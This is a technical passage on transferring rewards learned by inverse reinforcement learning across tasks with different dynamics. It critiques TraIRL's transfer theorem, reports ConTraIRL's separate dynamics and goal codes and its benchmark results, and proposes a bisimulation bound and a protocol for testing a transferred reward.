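TraIRL comes with a theorem about when its reward transfers. The theorem measures how differently two policies distribute their visits over the codes, using the Kantorovich distance. It makes two assumptions:

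- The expert in the new task and the expert in each source task are within αε of each other.
- In each source task, the policy trained with the learned reward is within (1 − α)ε of the expert.

The policy trained in the source task is then within ε of the expert in the new task, by the triangle inequality. Gui and Doshi define a reward as transferable when this holds. But the definition does not involve the policy that the reward produces in the new task, and it does not bound the error in the reward or the loss of return.

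In an invented example, both assumptions hold with a distance of zero, yet the recovered reward can be the reverse of the true one. A walker makes one move and ends up in sun or shade. In the source courtyards, a crowd carries her into the sun 80 per cent of the time, whatever she does. In the new courtyard she chooses freely, and because she values sun at log 4, or 1.39, more than shade, she again ends up in the sun 80 per cent of the time. Any reward reproduces the visits in the source courtyards, including one that values shade at 1.39 more than sun. With that reward, she would end up in the shade 80 per cent of the time in the new courtyard.

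The first assumption also requires knowing how the expert behaves in the new task, which the learner normally doesn't. To check it, Gui and Doshi trained experts in the new task. On Half Cheetah, the distances between the source experts and the new expert were 0.62 and 0.55 on codes, and 2.83 and 2.10 on fine states. But codes and fine states use different units, and halving every code would halve the distances without bringing the tasks closer in any useful sense.

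Dividing each distance by the distance between the two source experts removes the units. The new expert is then 1.7 and 1.5 times as far away on codes, and 2.1 and 1.5 times as far on fine states. For Ant, the ratios are 2.2 to 2.5 on codes and 1.6 to 1.7 on fine states, so by this measure the new Ant tasks are no closer to the old ones on codes than on fine states.

### Separate codes for dynamics and goals

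TraIRL uses one code for everything the tasks share, so it has difficulty when both the dynamics and the goal change. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) considers new tasks that combine dynamics and a goal that the learner has seen separately but not together. For example, the learner may have seen a robot run forwards on its front leg and walk backwards on both legs, but never run forwards on both.

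ConTraIRL trains two encoders. One gives similar codes to expert states with the same dynamics, whatever the goal, and the other gives similar codes to states with the same goal, whatever the dynamics. Both compare states only at the same stage of the behaviour, which a label supplied by the environment indicates. The reward for a state is

(its dynamics code) · (average expert dynamics code) + (its goal code) · (average expert goal code),

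where the averages come from expert states at the same stage. The learner can take the two averages from different source tasks and combine them for a new pairing.

The learner also receives anchors, which are some of the expert's states from the new task. In the main tests, the anchors were 20 per cent of the states in one expert trajectory. The table gives returns as a share of the expert's return. PCIL rewards states that resemble the expert's in a learned encoding, and SFM directly matches the expert's expected features.

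| Method | Ant | Half Cheetah | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| PCIL | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| SFM | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| TraIRL | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

When the goal stayed fixed and only the dynamics changed, TraIRL and ConTraIRL both scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Separating the codes therefore seems to help with new combinations of dynamics and goal, but not with new dynamics alone. When a single encoder replaced the two separate ones, ConTraIRL's score fell to 0.27 on Ant and to just under 0.6 on Half Cheetah and Walker.

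The results depend heavily on the number of anchors. On Half Cheetah, ConTraIRL's score fell from 0.95 to 0.53 with half as many anchors, to 0.27 with a quarter as many, and to 0.04 with none. Gui and colleagues say their work does not cover transfer without any data from the new task.

The separation between the goal and dynamics codes is also incomplete. A simple classifier identified the goal from the dynamics code 44 per cent of the time (25 per cent by chance) and the dynamics from the goal code 35 per cent of the time (20 per cent by chance). In a simulated robot-arm test with new combinations of obstacles and tasks, ConTraIRL succeeded 62 per cent of the time, twice as often as the next best method.

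The stage labels contribute information too. Rules fixed in advance assign each state to one of 20 stages, using quantities such as speed, position and elapsed time. The rules can differ between dynamics, so whoever writes them must already know what progress looks like in each environment. The reward measures resemblance to an expert at the same stage, so it is also hard to interpret as a description of what the expert wants.

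ConTraIRL's theory, like TraIRL's, is about visits. Part of the theory replaces log(1 + exp x) with a straight line that is accurate only near x = 0. With the temperature used in the experiments, x can range from −29 to 29. At x = −29, the true value is almost zero, but the line gives about −14.

### Comparing the consequences of actions

A bisimulation metric between decision problems would compare what the actions do, not only which codes the experts visit. If the problems have the same actions, the learner can pool their states into one set, with no transitions between the problems, and calculate the existing metric of Ferns and colleagues on that set. In the earlier example with the sunny and shady benches, the spots s and t could lie in different courtyards and their distance would still be 0.95.

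Suppose every state in the new problem has a match in the old one within distance δ. The Q-values of each action then differ by at most δ between matched states. An action that is best in the old state is therefore at most 2δ worse in the new state than the best action there. Copying the old optimal policy loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in total.

The metric would detect the problem with the crowded courtyards. Trying to enter the shade leads to the sun 80 per cent of the time in the old courtyard and never in the new one. Each walk ends after one move, so there is no discounting. The distance between the starting points is therefore 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11, although the experts' visits match perfectly. The distance is the same under the reversed reward, so here the learner would not need to know which place she prefers.

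The metric generally requires a reward, but the learner can use candidate features instead, as it did when choosing cells. The learner also needs a model of the new transitions. If the actions differ, as they do between Ant and Half Cheetah, someone must first decide which actions in one correspond to which in the other.

### Testing a transferred reward

A high return in one new environment can come from a fortunate setting or an added bonus. The following protocol helps to separate the contribution of the coarse states from these:

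1. Choose at least two training environments, and calculate the second principal angle between their fine dynamics. If the angle is no larger than the errors in the estimated transitions could produce, choose a different pair.
2. Hold out two further sets of dynamics. Use one to choose settings such as the gradient penalty, and keep the other for a single final test. At least one should give the demonstrator control over something that she could not influence during training.
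3. Fit the reward on the coarse states. As a control, fit another on fine states using the same demonstrations, the same form of reward and the same amount of tuning.
4. Train new policies under both rewards in the final test environment. Also train one with a constant reward and, if the method adds a goal bonus, one with the bonus alone.
5. Compare returns under the true reward if it is known. Otherwise, compare how well each policy predicts the actions of a demonstrator in that environment, and do not use her data for fitting.
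6. Compare the rewards themselves. In a simulation with a known reward, use a distance that ignores potential shaping under the new dynamics. Elsewhere, check whether the coarse and fine rewards rank the same routes in the same order, using routes with the same start, end and duration.

Comparing the coarse reward with the fine-state control helps to locate a failure:

| Coarse reward in the new dynamics | Fine reward in the new dynamics | Likely explanation |
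|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The demonstrations determine enough of the reward, and merging does little harm |
| Works | Fails | Merging removed details specific to the training environments |
| Fails | Works | The coarse states omit something that the reward depends on |
| Fails | Fails | The training environments were too similar, or the new one requires behaviour that they never showed |

If both rewards work but rank routes differently, the test environment does not distinguish between them. The learner should then look for dynamics under which the two rewards predict different actions, and record a demonstrator under those dynamics.
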